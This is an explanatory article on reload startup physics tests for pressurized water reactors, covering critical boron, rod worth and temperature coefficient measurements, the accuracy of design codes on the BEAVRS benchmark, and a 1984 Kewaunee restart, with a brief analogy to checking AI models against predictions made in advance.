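# Measured against predicted: reactor startup physics tests, and what the same check would require for AI

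## What low-power physics tests measure and why

Low-power physics tests are measurements that a nuclear reactor's operators make on a new or refuelled core before it produces useful power. The core's designers compute the expected result of each measurement beforehand. The operators raise the power only if the measured values agree with the computed ones within limits they fixed in advance.

The pressurized water reactor (PWR) is the most common type of power reactor. Every year or two, its operators shut it down, replace roughly a third of the fuel and rearrange the rest, so each restart begins with a core that has never been run. Two standards, both titled *Reload Startup Physics Tests for Pressurized Water Reactors*, set out the minimum tests for that restart. The American Nuclear Society reaffirmed its standard, ANSI/ANS-19.6.1 (2019), in 2024. The International Organization for Standardization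 (ISO) based its own, ISO 18077 (2022), on the American text.

### Chain reactions and reactivity

A reactor core gets its heat from fission. A uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the core or are absorbed without causing fission, and the rest split more nuclei. The ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one is called k. When k is exactly 1, the chain reaction sustains itself at a constant rate, and engineers call the core critical. Every reactor running at steady power is critical, so the term does not imply danger. When k is below 1, the core is subcritical and the reaction dies away. When k is above 1, the core is supercritical and the reaction grows.

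In a working reactor k stays very close to 1, so engineers prefer to state how far it is from 1. They call this distance reactivity:

ρ = (k − 1)/k

Reactor physicists express reactivity in hundred-thousandths, or pcm. A core with k = 1.001 has a reactivity of about 100 pcm, and one with k = 0.95 has about −5,260 pcm.

To get a feeling for the size of a pcm, it helps to know about late neutrons. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out seconds or even a minute after the fission, from the decay of the fragments. If the reactivity stays well under 650 pcm, the chain reaction cannot grow without these stragglers, and the power changes slowly enough for people to follow. Above 650 pcm it no longer needs them, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give the usual equation:

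dP/dt = (ρ − β)P/l + Σ λᵢCᵢ

Here P is the power, β is the fraction of neutrons that are emitted late, l is the average life of a neutron, and Cᵢ is the amount of late-emitting fragments in each of six groups, which decay at rates λᵢ. The total ρ is the sum of separate terms for the boron, the control rods, the fuel temperature, the water temperature, steam bubbles, and xenon (a fission product that absorbs neutrons strongly). Each term also depends on the state of the core, so nobody can work out the total with a quick hand calculation.

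No instrument reads reactivity directly. Operators watch how fast the neutron signal changes and work backwards. After a small step in reactivity the signal settles into exponential growth, multiplying by e in a fixed time T, and the so-called inhour equation turns T into reactivity. Samuel Bays of Idaho National Laboratory gives it in a survey of past practice, *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (2024):

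ρ = l*/T + Σ βᵢ/(1 + λᵢT)

where l* is the time between neutron generations and βᵢ the share of late neutrons in each group. PWR operators use a device called a reactivity computer, which calculates the reactivity continuously from the signal of a neutron detector. Both methods need values for the late neutrons, and those values come from calculation or earlier experiments. So even the "measured" side of the comparison has some theory in it.

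### Boron and control rods

A freshly loaded core holds more fuel than it needs to be critical, because the fuel has to last until the next shutdown. To offset the excess, operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water, where the boron absorbs neutrons evenly throughout the core. They dilute it over the following months as the fuel burns. Many cores also contain burnable absorbers, solid material fixed in the fuel assemblies that is used up as it absorbs neutrons.

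Boron is slow to add or remove, so for quick changes operators use control rods, which they can drop into the core within seconds. The rods move in groups called banks. *Core Reactivity* (2004), the standard notes for Westinghouse plants from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes four control banks, which operators move in sequence to adjust the reactor, and at least two shutdown banks, which they hold out of the core during operation and reserve for shutting the reactor down.

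### What the operators measure

The **critical boron concentration** is the parts per million (ppm) of boron in the coolant at which the core is exactly critical with the rods in a stated position, usually all of them withdrawn or nearly so. It reflects the combined reactivity of everything in the core. Too much uranium-235 in the fuel or a missing burnable absorber raises it, and too little uranium-235 lowers it. The NRC's *Core Reactivity*, written for the AP1000 reactor, equates a reactivity difference of 1,000 pcm with roughly 100 ppm, so an error of 10 ppm corresponds to about 100 pcm. Because the measurement is a single total, it can't locate a fault, and swapping two assemblies may hardly change it.

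Boron dilution, in which unborated water accidentally enters the coolant, is the accident that depends most clearly on the critical boron concentration. The time operators have to stop it depends on the gap between the coolant's boron concentration and the concentration at which the core would go critical. The NRC describes an automatic system in the U.S. EPR, another PWR design, that shuts off the source of the unborated water before the core reaches that point. If the predicted critical concentration were too low, the real gap would be smaller than calculated.

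**Rod worth** is the reactivity that a control rod, or a bank of rods moved together, removes when fully inserted. For the safety analysis to hold, it must be neither too small nor too large. Weak rods might fail to shut the reactor down. An unexpectedly strong rod would add too much reactivity if operators or a faulty controller withdrew it by accident, or if its housing broke and the pressure shot it out of the core (a rod ejection).

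A rod that has lost absorber or come loose from its drive has a low measured worth. Misplaced fuel can also affect the measurement, because a rod removes more reactivity where there are more neutrons around it. An overly reactive assembly near one bank raises that bank's measured worth and lowers the others'. ISO treats the pattern of errors across the banks as a first indication, though a weak one, of how power spreads through the core. One reason ISO gives for measuring rod worth at startup is that operators can't infer it from anything they see during normal running.

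The **isothermal temperature coefficient** is the change in reactivity per degree when fuel and coolant warm up together. It combines the effects of the fuel and the water. Hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, which always lowers reactivity. The water's effect, called the moderator temperature coefficient, can be positive or negative. Water slows neutrons to the speeds at which they most readily split uranium-235, so reactivity falls as the water warms and becomes less dense. But less dense water also means less boron between the fuel rods, which raises reactivity. With enough dissolved boron, the increase is larger than the decrease, and the moderator coefficient is positive.

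A negative moderator coefficient steadies the reactor because a rise in power warms the water, which pushes the power back down, whereas a positive coefficient increases it further. The NRC therefore sets upper and lower limits on the coefficient. For accidents that overheat the core, such as a loss of feedwater, a loss of coolant flow or a runaway rod withdrawal, analysts assume the least negative value the limits allow. For accidents that overcool the core, they assume the most negative value, since colder water then adds reactivity. Operators measure the isothermal coefficient and subtract the computed effect of the fuel to get the moderator coefficient.

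A missing burnable absorber also shows up in this measurement. Without it, the core needs more boron to stay critical, and the extra boron makes the coefficient less negative than predicted. Most faults affect more than one measurement, so ISO advises users to interpret the results together.

**Shutdown margin** is the amount of reactivity by which the control rods would hold the core subcritical if the most effective rod were stuck out of the core. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that all the rods together are worth 7,000 pcm and the strongest is worth 1,000, which leaves 6,000 without it. When a reactor drops from full power to zero, its fuel and water cool, which adds, say, 2,500 pcm of reactivity that the rods must offset. The margin is then 3,500 pcm. If every rod were 10% weaker than computed, the margin would fall by 17%, to 2,900 pcm.

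The most demanding case for that margin is usually a broken steam pipe. For the U.S. EPR, the NRC takes the limiting case to be a complete break of a main steam line inside the containment building at the end of the core's life, when little boron is left and the moderator coefficient is most negative. As steam escapes, the coolant cools and reactivity rises until the affected steam generator has boiled dry. The reactor may return to some power even after the rods have dropped, and the margin is there to keep that from damaging the fuel. After a refuelling, operators compute the margin from design values and confirm the main inputs, above all the rod worths, rather than measuring the whole margin in a single test.

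### From fuel loading to full power

The first defence against misplaced fuel is a written loading procedure. One in the NRC's files, for a plant's first core, specifies the identification number, enrichment and insert for every position, the order in which the assemblies go in, and the temporary neutron detectors that monitor the core as it fills. It also requires staff to check that boron is uniform throughout the coolant. After the vessel is closed, operators bring the water to operating temperature and pressure and time how long the control rods take to drop.

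The operators then approach criticality by extrapolation. A subcritical core multiplies the neutrons from a source by a factor M = 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at k = 0.9, 20 at k = 0.95 and 100 at k = 0.99. As the operators withdraw rods or dilute the boron, they plot 1/M and extrapolate the curve to zero, which marks the critical point. Bays points out that a curve that sags makes criticality look nearer than it is, which is a safe mistake, but one that bulges makes it look further away.

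Reaching criticality already tests a prediction, before anyone has measured a coefficient. Bays describes the step before criticality as "We will go critical where we say we will" and the step after it as "We went critical where we said we would."

The reactor is now at hot zero power, which means it is critical and at operating temperature and pressure, with almost no heat from fission and almost no xenon. For the boron measurement, the operators need the control rods at a stated position, but the core is rarely exactly critical there. In one procedure from the NRC's files, they hold a bank of rods within 100 pcm of the end of its travel, move it to the end, and read the small change in reactivity on the reactivity computer. They average about three of these readings and correct the boron measurement for the difference. To get the temperature coefficient, they warm and cool the coolant by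 a few degrees and divide the change in reactivity by the change in temperature. The classic method for measuring rod worth is to dilute the boron slowly while inserting a bank in steps to keep the core near critical, then add up the reactivity changes from the steps.

ISO assigns each comparison to a power range, and operators may not move to the next power level until they have resolved any failure at the current one.

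| Share of full power | What the operators compare with the prediction |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Critical boron concentration with all rods out; rod worths; isothermal temperature coefficient |
| 0 to 30% | Symmetry of the neutron flux across the core, or a direct map of the power distribution |
| 30 to 50% | A direct map, if they do not have one yet; they need it before passing 50% |
| 50 to 80% | The power distribution results so far, taken together, before passing 80% |
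| Above 90% | A map at full power; the reactivity change between hot zero power and full power |

A flux map is the best check for fuel in the wrong place. Operators run small neutron detectors through the core, or read ones fixed inside it, and compare the power of each assembly with the computed value. The map protects the fuel directly because the limits on a core concern its hottest spot, which is hard to infer from an average. A misloaded assembly or a dropped rod shows up as a local bump or dip in power, and a "finger" broken off a control rod may too. The last line of the table relates to the shutdown margin, because the reactivity the core loses as it rises to full power returns as power falls, and the rods must overcome it to shut the reactor down.

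### Why the tests come at almost no power

One reason to test at low power is to keep heat from affecting the measurement. Fission heat changes the temperature of the fuel and the water, and both change the reactivity that the operators are trying to measure. The power level at which this begins is called the point of adding heat. The NRC's examination bank for reactor operators includes a question about it. If an operator briefly withdraws rods from a core that is critical below that point, power rises until it reaches the point, and then the heating levels it off. Below the point, fuel and water are at the same temperature throughout the core, xenon is negligible, and the conditions in the reactor can match those in the calculation almost exactly. At higher power, an error in the calculated effect of the rods could offset an error in the calculated effect of fuel temperature, and both could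 go unnoticed.

The other reason for testing at low power is safety. To measure a rod bank, operators have to move it to positions that the normal rules forbid. The NRC's *PHYSICS TESTS Exceptions*, which covers the two McGuire reactors in North Carolina, lets them suspend several of those rules as long as power stays at or below 5%, the coolant stays at or above 541°F (283°C) and the shutdown margin is intact. If power goes over 5%, the only acceptable action is to open the breakers that drop the rods. A bad surprise at this stage causes a delay, whereas at full power it would come when the fuel was hot and the margins were already partly used up.

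The moderator coefficient is least negative with the rods out and the reactor at hot zero power, so a core that meets the upper limit there will also meet it at higher power.

### What counts as passing

Both standards cover a PWR's reloads but not its first core. They assume that designers use already accepted methods and that the new core will behave within the range of experience from that plant and its sister plants. When a reload departs from that experience, for example with a new fuel design or a large change in enrichment, ISO advises users to consider more testing. The American Nuclear Society has a separate standard for first-of-a-kind advanced reactors.

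ISO sets four conditions for including a test in the minimum programme. The test must measure an important property of the core, operators must be unable to infer its result from the other tests, and it must not reduce the shutdown margin below the required level. The fourth condition, which matters most for any comparison with other fields, is that the measurement must be accurate and an accurate prediction must exist. If the expected difference between the two is large, agreement within that range proves little, and a real fault can go unnoticed.

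The standards distinguish two kinds of limit. A **review criterion** limits how far the measured value can differ from the predicted value in either direction. It is based on experience of how closely the two normally agree, so a miss is unusual and needs an explanation. An **acceptance criterion** comes from the safety analysis or the plant's licence. It usually applies in only one direction, and a miss must be resolved before the plant can proceed. ISO 18077 uses only review criteria and leaves acceptance criteria to each plant, because each plant has its own safety analysis.

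A table of startup criteria from one American plant, in the NRC's files, shows the difference. For the isothermal temperature coefficient, the review criterion is that the measured value be close to the predicted one, and the acceptance criterion is that the coefficient be negative in the operating range. A coefficient could be far more negative than predicted and so meet the acceptance criterion but fail the review criterion. That result would not breach the licence, but it would show that the prediction was wrong.

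The consequences of failing a review criterion are less clear than the definitions suggest. The body of the ISO standard calls for resolving any failure to meet a review or acceptance criterion before power is raised. Its annex, which is guidance, allows testing and the power increase to continue after a single review criterion is failed. The instructions for acceptance criteria are firmer. If the moderator coefficient of an AP1000 exceeds its upper limit, the NRC gives the operators 24 hours to impose limits on boron and rod position that bring it back within the limit. If they don't, they have six hours to make the reactor subcritical.

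A result outside any of the limits does not by itself show what went wrong. The operators first check for a measurement error or a difference between the actual and assumed conditions. They repeat the test or try another method, and they tell the designers. The NRC's notes on the McGuire reactors, *Core Reactivity*, list three possible causes of a mismatch between measured and predicted boron. The conditions when the staff took the sample may have differed from those assumed, in which case the designers recompute the prediction. Something physical may have changed in the core, which the staff must evaluate and, if possible, correct. Or the calculation may be wrong, in which case the designers must revise the models, which the rest of the safety analysis also depends on.

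So the test checks the designers' understanding of the core as well as the core itself. One can also ask whether the developer of an AI model can write down, before the measurement, what the model will do and how large a prediction error would show that the developer had misunderstood it.

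## How the predictions are computed and how accurate they are

Designers predict a core's properties with a design code, software that calculates them from the core's geometry, materials, burnup and nuclear data. Burnup is the energy the fuel has released per kilogram of uranium, so it tracks how much the fuel's composition has changed. Vendors and plant owners keep most of these calculations private, along with the measurements that test them. One of the few detailed public cases is BEAVRS, a description of a commercial PWR that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first published in 2013 and has since revised. The company that supplied the data remains anonymous.

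*Benchmark for Evaluation And Validation of Reactor Simulations* (Horelik, Herman and colleagues, 2018) describes a core of 193 fuel assemblies. Each assembly is a 17 by 17 lattice with 264 fuel rods, 24 tubes that can hold control rods or burnable absorbers, and one tube for a detector. The measurements come from the plant's first two cycles (the periods between refuellings) and include the startup tests for each.

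### What goes into the calculation

The analysts enter the dimensions of the fuel, such as the pellet radius (3.92 mm), and the materials in and around the core. They also enter the enrichment of the assemblies, the position of every absorber, and the temperature and boron content of the water. They simplify where they can. *Integral Full Core Multi-Physics PWR Benchmark with Measured Data* (Kumar, Liang and colleagues, 2018) gives average enrichments of 1.610%, 2.400% and 3.102% for the three batches of fuel in the first core. The assemblies within a batch differ so little that an analyst can treat all 193 as three types.

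Some inputs are guesses. MIT had no dimensions for the spring at the top of each fuel rod, so it adapted one from another reactor's fuel. That guess hardly matters, because the spring sits above the uranium. The composition of an absorber matters much more. *Multi-Cycle PWR Modeling with DRAGON and PARCS* (Meunier, 2024) mentions a note in an old report on the Zion-2 reactor in Illinois, suggesting that the glass in the burnable absorbers, usually called Pyrex, may have been a similar glass called Tempax. Pyrex contains 12.9% boron oxide by weight and Tempax 17.5%, which would make Tempax a considerably stronger absorber.

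Even with perfect inputs, the code models the core as designed, which differs slightly from the core as built and loaded. At hot zero power, the BEAVRS detectors showed a power tilt of about 10% from one corner of the core to the opposite one. The loading pattern is symmetric, so every simulation gives a symmetric result. The MIT group's leading explanation is that the assemblies leaned against the surrounding steel during loading and left a wider water gap in one corner. The tilt shrank as the fuel burned, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. MIT also offers a version of the data with the tilt removed, but warns that nobody has established whether the correction is valid.

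### From nuclear data to a single assembly

All the codes start from nuclear data, mostly cross sections. A cross section expresses the chance that a neutron of a given energy will react with a given nucleus, as if the nucleus were a target of a certain area. Physicists derive these values from experiments and theory and publish them in libraries. The main European library is JEFF, and the main American one is ENDF/B.

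A library covers neutron energies from about 10 millionths of an electronvolt to 20 million electronvolts, with thousands of points for a single reaction. That is too much detail for a whole core. Meunier's first step is therefore to sort the energies into 295 groups and compute one average cross section for each:

σ_g = ∫σ(E)φ(E)dE / ∫φ(E)dE

Here σ(E) is the cross section at energy E, φ(E) is the neutron flux (roughly, how many neutrons are moving at that energy), and both integrals run over group g. Weighting by the flux keeps the total number of reactions in the group unchanged.

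The second step is to model one fuel assembly at a time. Meunier uses DRAGON, an open-source code from Polytechnique Montréal, to compute the flux in a flat slice through an assembly, rod by rod. DRAGON treats the edges of the slice as mirrors, as if identical assemblies surrounded it. It then averages out the individual rods by replacing the slice with a uniform block that has the same reaction rates, and reduces the 295 energy groups to two, one for fast neutrons and one for slow.

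The composition of the fuel changes as it burns, so DRAGON repeats the calculation at 25 levels of burnup. At each level it also varies one condition at a time (the water density, the boron concentration, the fuel temperature or the control rods) and stores the results in a table.

Two pieces of fuel with the same burnup can also differ in reactivity if they burned in different conditions. Near the top of a PWR core, where the water is hotter and less dense, more uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can itself fission. To account for this, Meunier burns the simulated fuel at three water densities, and both with and without the glass absorbers. The full set of tables for one reactor took about a day to compute on 25 processor cores.

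### From the assembly to the whole core

The third step is to put the blocks together. Meunier does this with PARCS, a core simulator from the University of Michigan that the NRC uses in its own safety assessments. PARCS divides each assembly into 20 blocks of fuel stacked between two reflecting layers, and balances the neutrons in every block. For a steady core the equation is:

−D_g∇²φ_g + Σ_r,g φ_g = Σ_g′≠g Σ_s,g′→g φ_g′ + (χ_g/k) Σ_g′ νΣ_f,g′ φ_g′

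The left side gives the neutrons of group g that leave a place, either by drifting away (D_g is the diffusion coefficient) or by being absorbed or changing energy (Σ_r,g). The right side gives the neutrons that arrive. Its first term is those that scatter in from the other group, and its second is new neutrons from fission, where ν is the number released per fission and χ_g is the share that start in group g. In a core that is not critical, the two sides balance only if the code divides the fission term by a number, k.

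At power, the flux determines how much heat each block produces, and that heat affects the fuel temperature and water density, which change the cross sections. PARCS looks up new cross sections in the tables and solves the equation again, repeating this loop until the answer stops changing. It then simulates burning a little of the fuel and starts the loop again. Predictions for hot zero power don't need this loop, but a reload contains used fuel, whose composition the designers know mainly from simulating its previous cycles. Errors from those cycles carry over into the next startup prediction.

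The predictions for the startup tests are then fairly easy to get. For the critical boron concentration, the code varies the boron until k equals 1. For the worth of a bank, it computes k with the bank out and with the bank in:

worth = 1/k_in − 1/k_out

The isothermal temperature coefficient is calculated from k at two temperatures a few degrees apart. Worths and coefficients are differences between two calculated values, so an error that shifts both values by the same amount cancels out. The boron prediction is not a difference of this kind, so the same error would remain in it.

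A more direct method, Monte Carlo, simulates the paths of a very large number of neutrons through the real geometry. It avoids the uniform blocks and the diffusion equation, but it takes so much computing time that designers do not yet use it routinely to follow a core through a cycle.

### How close the results come

The table shows the BEAVRS measurements for the first core at hot zero power. The operators inserted the banks one after another, so each worth is that of the last bank added. A dash means MIT lists no value. The calculated boron concentration comes from Kumar and colleagues, who used the commercial codes CASMO-5 and SIMULATE-3. The calculated worths come from a separate published calculation and have standard deviations of 16 to 21 pcm.

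| Banks inserted | Critical boron (ppm) | Temperature coefficient (pcm/°F) | Measured worth (pcm) | Calculated worth (pcm) | Calculated minus measured (pcm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 975 measured, 958 calculated (−17) | −1.75 | – | – | – |
| D | 902 | −2.75 | 788 ± 29 | 766 | −22 |
| D, C | 810 | −8.01 | 1,203 ± 32 | 1,187 | −16 |
| D, C, B | – | – | 1,171 ± 31 | 1,203 | +32 |
| D, C, B, A | 686 | – | 548 ± 26 | 552 | +4 |
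| The same plus SE | – | – | 461 ± 25 | 476 | +15 |
| The same plus SD | – | – | 772 ± 28 | 718 | −54 |
| The same plus SC | 508 | – | 1,099 ± 31 | 1,143 | +44 |
| Sum of the seven worths | – | – | 6,042 | 6,045 | +3 |

The worst result is for bank SD, which the calculation puts 7% below the measured value. That difference is about 1.6 times the combined uncertainty of the measurement and the calculation, so none of the seven differences is good evidence of an error. The calculated and measured sums agree to within 3 pcm only because the differences for individual banks cancel, so checking only the total would not reveal the difference for bank SD.

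The uncertainties in the table are estimates. Very little information survives about the accuracy of the original measurements, so Kumar and colleagues took figures from four nearly identical Korean reactors that used similar methods. The boron measurements in those reactors agreed to within about 8 ppm. After allowing for the small rod movement that the boron test involves, Kumar and colleagues estimated the uncertainty at 22 ppm.

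Other codes do about as well on the boron and the rods. *BEAVRS Benchmark Evaluation with CASMO5 and SIMULATE5* (2021), a paper from Studsvik, which makes both codes, reports a boron error of at most 10 ppm for the first core and 25 ppm for the second. Its predicted rod worths are off by 0.7% on average, with a spread of 3.8% and every error below 10%. *Verification and Validation of the VANGARD Pinwise Nodal Code* (Jeon and Kochunas, 2026) also reports good agreement on all three quantities. MIT's first attempt, a Monte Carlo calculation in *Benchmark for evaluation and validation of reactor simulations (BEAVRS)*, differed from the measured boron and rod values by about 100 pcm on average.

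The temperature coefficient is harder to predict. Several published calculations for the first core miss it by about 1 pcm/°F, when the measured value with all rods out is only −1.75 pcm/°F. The measurement uncertainty is 0.3 pcm per kelvin, or about 0.17 pcm/°F. Kumar and colleagues give it as 0.54 pcm/°F because they multiplied by 1.8 instead of dividing. The miss is around six times the corrected uncertainty, so it probably reflects a fault in the models or in the description of the core.

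The measured values can be wrong too. For three years, MIT's specification gave one critical boron concentration for the second core as 1,237 ppm instead of 1,273 ppm, because someone had swapped two digits. The 36 ppm error was larger than the typical error of the codes that people were testing against the specification.

### Where the errors come from

Meunier modelled seven cycles at three older PWRs: Almaraz-2 in Spain, Fessenheim-2 in France and Turkey Point-3 in Florida. Meunier and Hursin later published a revised version of the work as *Modeling, verification and validation of multiple PWR depletion cycles* (2025). In the original, the predicted boron concentration stayed within 40 ppm of the measurements over two cycles at Almaraz and within 25 ppm at Fessenheim. Errors in the predicted rod worths at Almaraz ranged from −9.8% to +6.7%.

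Predictions could match the measured boron and still be wrong elsewhere. At the start of Fessenheim's second cycle, some predicted detector signals were off by as much as 35%. Meunier describes the part of the software that reconstructs those signals as preliminary, so the error may come from there rather than from the core calculation.

It is harder to tell how much of the error comes from the nuclear data. Meunier compares the boron results with an error band that an earlier study attributed to uncertainty in the data, and for Turkey Point he gives an acceptable range of ±50 ppm. If a range of the same width applies to Almaraz, imperfect data could account for the whole error there, though this doesn't show that they did. Meunier also tested the effect of the data more directly by running the same model with three nuclear data libraries and comparing the results with 45 measurements of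 boron and rod worth. The average error was −0.6% with an older version of JEFF, −11.3% with a test version of its successor and −10.2% with ENDF/B-VIII.0.

Those averages probably exaggerate the difference between the libraries, because Meunier divides each error by the measured boron concentration, which falls towards zero at the end of a cycle. An error of 20 ppm is 2% when the core needs 1,000 ppm and 20% when it needs 100 ppm. Meunier draws no conclusion from so few points. On BEAVRS, the Studsvik paper found no significant difference between two versions of ENDF/B, and in another comparison the Japanese and American libraries differed by about 15 ppm in the boron during operation. So the data seem to have a real but modest effect there, and nobody has shown that one percentage holds for all cores and codes.

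The largest error in Meunier's study was at Turkey Point, where the predicted boron was roughly 100 ppm too high from the first day. A comparison of a single assembly had already shown signs of the problem. DRAGON gave k = 1.062, while POLARIS, a code from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, gave 1.051. The difference is about 1,000 pcm, or roughly 100 ppm of boron, which matches the excess. The cause was a mistake in the chemical composition Meunier had entered for the assembly, not the nuclear data. This mistake produced a larger error than the choice of library did on BEAVRS.

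### How a regulator comes to accept a code

Developers validate a code by comparing its results with measurements from as many past cores as they can. For each quantity, the comparison should give a bias, which is the average difference between calculated and measured values, and an uncertainty, which describes how widely individual differences scatter around that average. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Benchmark Calculation for BEAVRS Cycles 1 and 2* helps validate the combination of POLARIS and PARCS, with separate comparisons for reactivity, rod worth, temperature coefficients and power peaks.

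The boron concentrations that Kumar and colleagues list for the first BEAVRS cycle show why bias and standard deviation should be reported separately. The average size of the error across 23 points is 25 ppm. The calculated value is too low at 21 of those points, so the errors are not random. The average signed error, or bias, is about −23 ppm, and the standard deviation is about 15 ppm. A designer could add 23 ppm to the next prediction and expect a smaller error overall. However, this would increase the error at the end of the cycle, where the last two calculated values are already too high, so a useful correction would have to change with burnup.

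The reactor maker Babcock & Wilcox used corrections like that in BAW-10120P, a report it submitted to the NRC in 1978. The public version, *Comparison of Core Physics Calculations with Measurements* (Woods, Wilson and Pettus, 1979), includes the NRC's review and the company's answers to questions. The report explains how operators measure each quantity, estimates the uncertainty of the measurements, and compares calculations with results from several of the company's reactors over up to three cycles.

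The NRC's reviewer, Walter Brooks, concluded that the company could calculate the worth of a rod bank to within the measurement uncertainty of about 7%. It could predict the boron concentration to within 20 ppm for cycles without separate burnable absorbers and 30 ppm for cycles with them. The calculations tended to overestimate the worth of a single ejected rod, by up to 170 pcm. Overestimating is the safer error for an ejection accident, because the analysis then assumes a larger increase in reactivity than would actually occur.

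The NRC asked the company for a table of the uncertainty to apply to each quantity. Woods and colleagues had average differences and standard deviations, but the company replied that it had too little data to put reliable confidence limits on them. It used deliberately pessimistic allowances instead. For the shutdown margin, it assumed that the rods could be 10% weaker than calculated, although the standard deviation of the total rod worth was less than 5%.

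In June 1979 the NRC declared the report acceptable for reference in licensing, so the company could cite it in later applications without arguing the whole case again, as long as the NRC's criteria did not change in a way that undermined the conclusions. The NRC also agreed to keep the full version confidential to protect the company's trade secrets, so outsiders could not check all of the evidence. Today the NRC has its own means of checking. It has published a PARCS model of the first BEAVRS cycle, tested against the plant's zero-power measurements.

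### Are the codes just tuned to the answers?

Analysts adjust their codes to past measurements, so good agreement with those measurements may partly reflect the adjustment. Babcock & Wilcox told the NRC that it used corrections that provide "an overall normalization of the model to operating plant data" and revised them as new data came in. For operation at power with burnable absorbers, the corrections reached about 70 ppm, more than twice the 30 ppm margin within which the NRC considered the boron concentration predictable in such cores. At hot zero power, the company applied a separate bias of 30 ppm.

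Tuning also happens in less visible ways. Meunier manually adjusted the flow of heat across the gap between the fuel and its metal tube until the fuel temperature matched the plants' reports. Everyone who computes BEAVRS today can look up the measured values first. An analyst will search for a mistake if the result is 100 ppm off, but will probably stop and publish if it is 20 ppm off. Meunier found the wrong composition at Turkey Point because the results were so far off, and a mistake that changes the result by only 20 ppm might still be there.

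Measurement error can also account for some of the difference between predicted and measured values. Kumar and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of the boron measurements during operation at 25 ppm, partly because the code's average error is also 25 ppm. But that average includes inaccuracies in the code itself. If analysts attribute the whole difference to the measurements, they can't use the same measurements to judge the code's accuracy.

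The best reply is that the prediction for a new core is fixed before anyone measures that core, so the designers can't have tuned the code to the result, even if they tuned it to every earlier startup. If a correction only fitted the peculiarities of old cores, it should fail on the next one. The tuning is also too crude to explain all of the agreement. Shifting the boron prediction by a constant doesn't make seven different rod worths match their measured values, and Babcock & Wilcox applied no corrections at power to cores that had never contained separate burnable absorbers. BEAVRS can no longer provide a blind test because its measurements are public, but every refuelling of a working reactor can.

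The reply holds only while the new core resembles the old ones. A bias that designers learned from one type of fuel may not apply to another, and the predictions went wrong at two reactors of unusual design, Japan's HTTR and France's Superphénix. Repeated tuning can also hide a fault. If a plant's boron instrument slowly drifts and the designers adjust the code to match it after each startup, the predictions will keep agreeing with the measurements, but the code will now include the instrument's error. Designers therefore have good reason to look for the cause of a difference before correcting for it.

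## A refuelled reactor checked against its predictions

The table of startup criteria discussed earlier, *Acceptance and Review Criteria for Reactor Tests* (1982), comes from Kewaunee, a small Westinghouse PWR in Wisconsin with 121 fuel assemblies. It is a page of Wisconsin Public Service Corporation's *Reactor Test Program, Kewaunee Nuclear Power Plant* (1982), which explains how the plant's owner ran each test and what it did if a result fell outside the limits. The owner's *Kewaunee Nuclear Power Plant Cycle 10 Startup Report* (1984) gives the results of one restart.

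For that restart, staff replaced 36 of the assemblies with fresh fuel. The reactor went critical at 9:21 p.m. on 5 May 1984, and staff measured the temperature coefficient about 14 hours later. The table below lists the results beside the limits. Staff measured the worth of Bank C, the "reference bank", directly and used it to work out the worths of the other five banks.

| Quantity | Review criterion | Acceptance criterion | Result in May 1984 |
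|---|---|---|---|
| Critical boron, all rods out | Within 50 ppm of prediction | Within 100 ppm of prediction | 1,308 ppm measured, 1,317 predicted (−9) |
| Isothermal temperature coefficient | Within 3 pcm/°F of prediction | Negative in the operating range | −4.6 and −3.6 pcm/°F measured, −5.9 predicted |
| Worth of bank C | Within 10% | None | 899 pcm measured, 942 predicted (−4.5%) |
| Worth of each other bank | Within 15% | None | Between −3.7% and +8.1% |
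| Sum of the six worths | Within 10% | No more than 10% below prediction | 4,521 pcm measured, 4,523 predicted (−0.05%) |

The boron tolerance is easier to compare with the others when converted to reactivity. When the staff inserted bank C, the critical boron concentration fell by 111 ppm and the reactivity computer measured 899 pcm, so each ppm of boron was worth about 8.1 pcm. The 9 ppm difference is therefore 73 pcm, while the review limit of 50 ppm is about 405 pcm and the acceptance limit of 100 ppm is about 810 pcm. The company doesn't explain why it chose these limits, but they fit the accuracy of the codes. Good codes usually predict the boron concentration at startup to within 20 or 30 ppm, so a miss of 50 ppm would be unusual enough to need an explanation.

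The staff measured the temperature coefficient once while cooling the water by 6°F and once while warming it by 4.5°F. The core was practically the same both times, so the 1 pcm/°F difference between the results gives a rough idea of how repeatable the measurement is. The average of the two results is 1.8 pcm/°F less negative than the prediction. A tolerance of 3 pcm/°F allows for that scatter and the error of about 1 pcm/°F that several codes make on BEAVRS.

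Individual banks get a wider tolerance than their sum because errors in different banks partly cancel. In 1984 bank B was 59 pcm stronger than predicted and bank C 43 pcm weaker, while the sum was off by only 2 pcm. The 15% also has to cover differences between codes. For the plant's fifth cycle, the owner predicted 941 pcm for bank B, and Exxon Nuclear, which supplied the fuel, predicted 1,012 pcm, a difference of 7%.

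### Why the limit on total worth has only one side

The acceptance limit on the sum protects the shutdown margin, and only weak rods reduce that margin. Wisconsin Public Service Corporation calculated the margin for the end of the cycle, when it is smallest. With the strongest rod stuck out, the remaining rods were worth 5,724 pcm. The company assumed they were 10% weaker than that, then subtracted the 3,090 pcm that the rods must offset when the reactor shuts down:

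5,724 × 0.9 − 3,090 = 2,062 pcm

The plant needed at least 2,000 pcm, so it had 62 pcm to spare. The margin would fall below the requirement if the rods were about 11.1% weaker than predicted, which is why a shortfall of more than 10% is unacceptable. If the rods were 10% stronger than predicted, the margin would rise to about 3,200 pcm. The review criterion also applies to rods that are too strong, because they make other accidents worse and show that the prediction was wrong.

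The limit was much looser at the start of the cycle, when the plant needed only 1,000 pcm. By the same arithmetic, the rods could then have been 41% too weak before the margin ran out. The startup test therefore protects mainly against a problem that would appear months later.

The 1979 edition of Wisconsin Public Service Corporation's *Reactor Test Program, Kewaunee Nuclear Power Plant* required the shutdown margin calculated from all the rods to be within 10% of the predicted value, which would rule out rods that were too strong as well as too weak. The 1982 edition limits only how far the margin can fall below the prediction.

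The staff measured each bank alone in the core, but a shutdown inserts all of them together, so the test did not measure the 5,724 pcm in the calculation. A bank is often worth more when others have already pushed the neutrons towards it. At the start of the cycle, the predicted worths of the six separate banks added up to 4,523 pcm, while the predicted worth of all the rods together was 5,988 pcm. The company assumed that if the predicted total for the separate banks was right to within 10%, the prediction for all the rods together was too.

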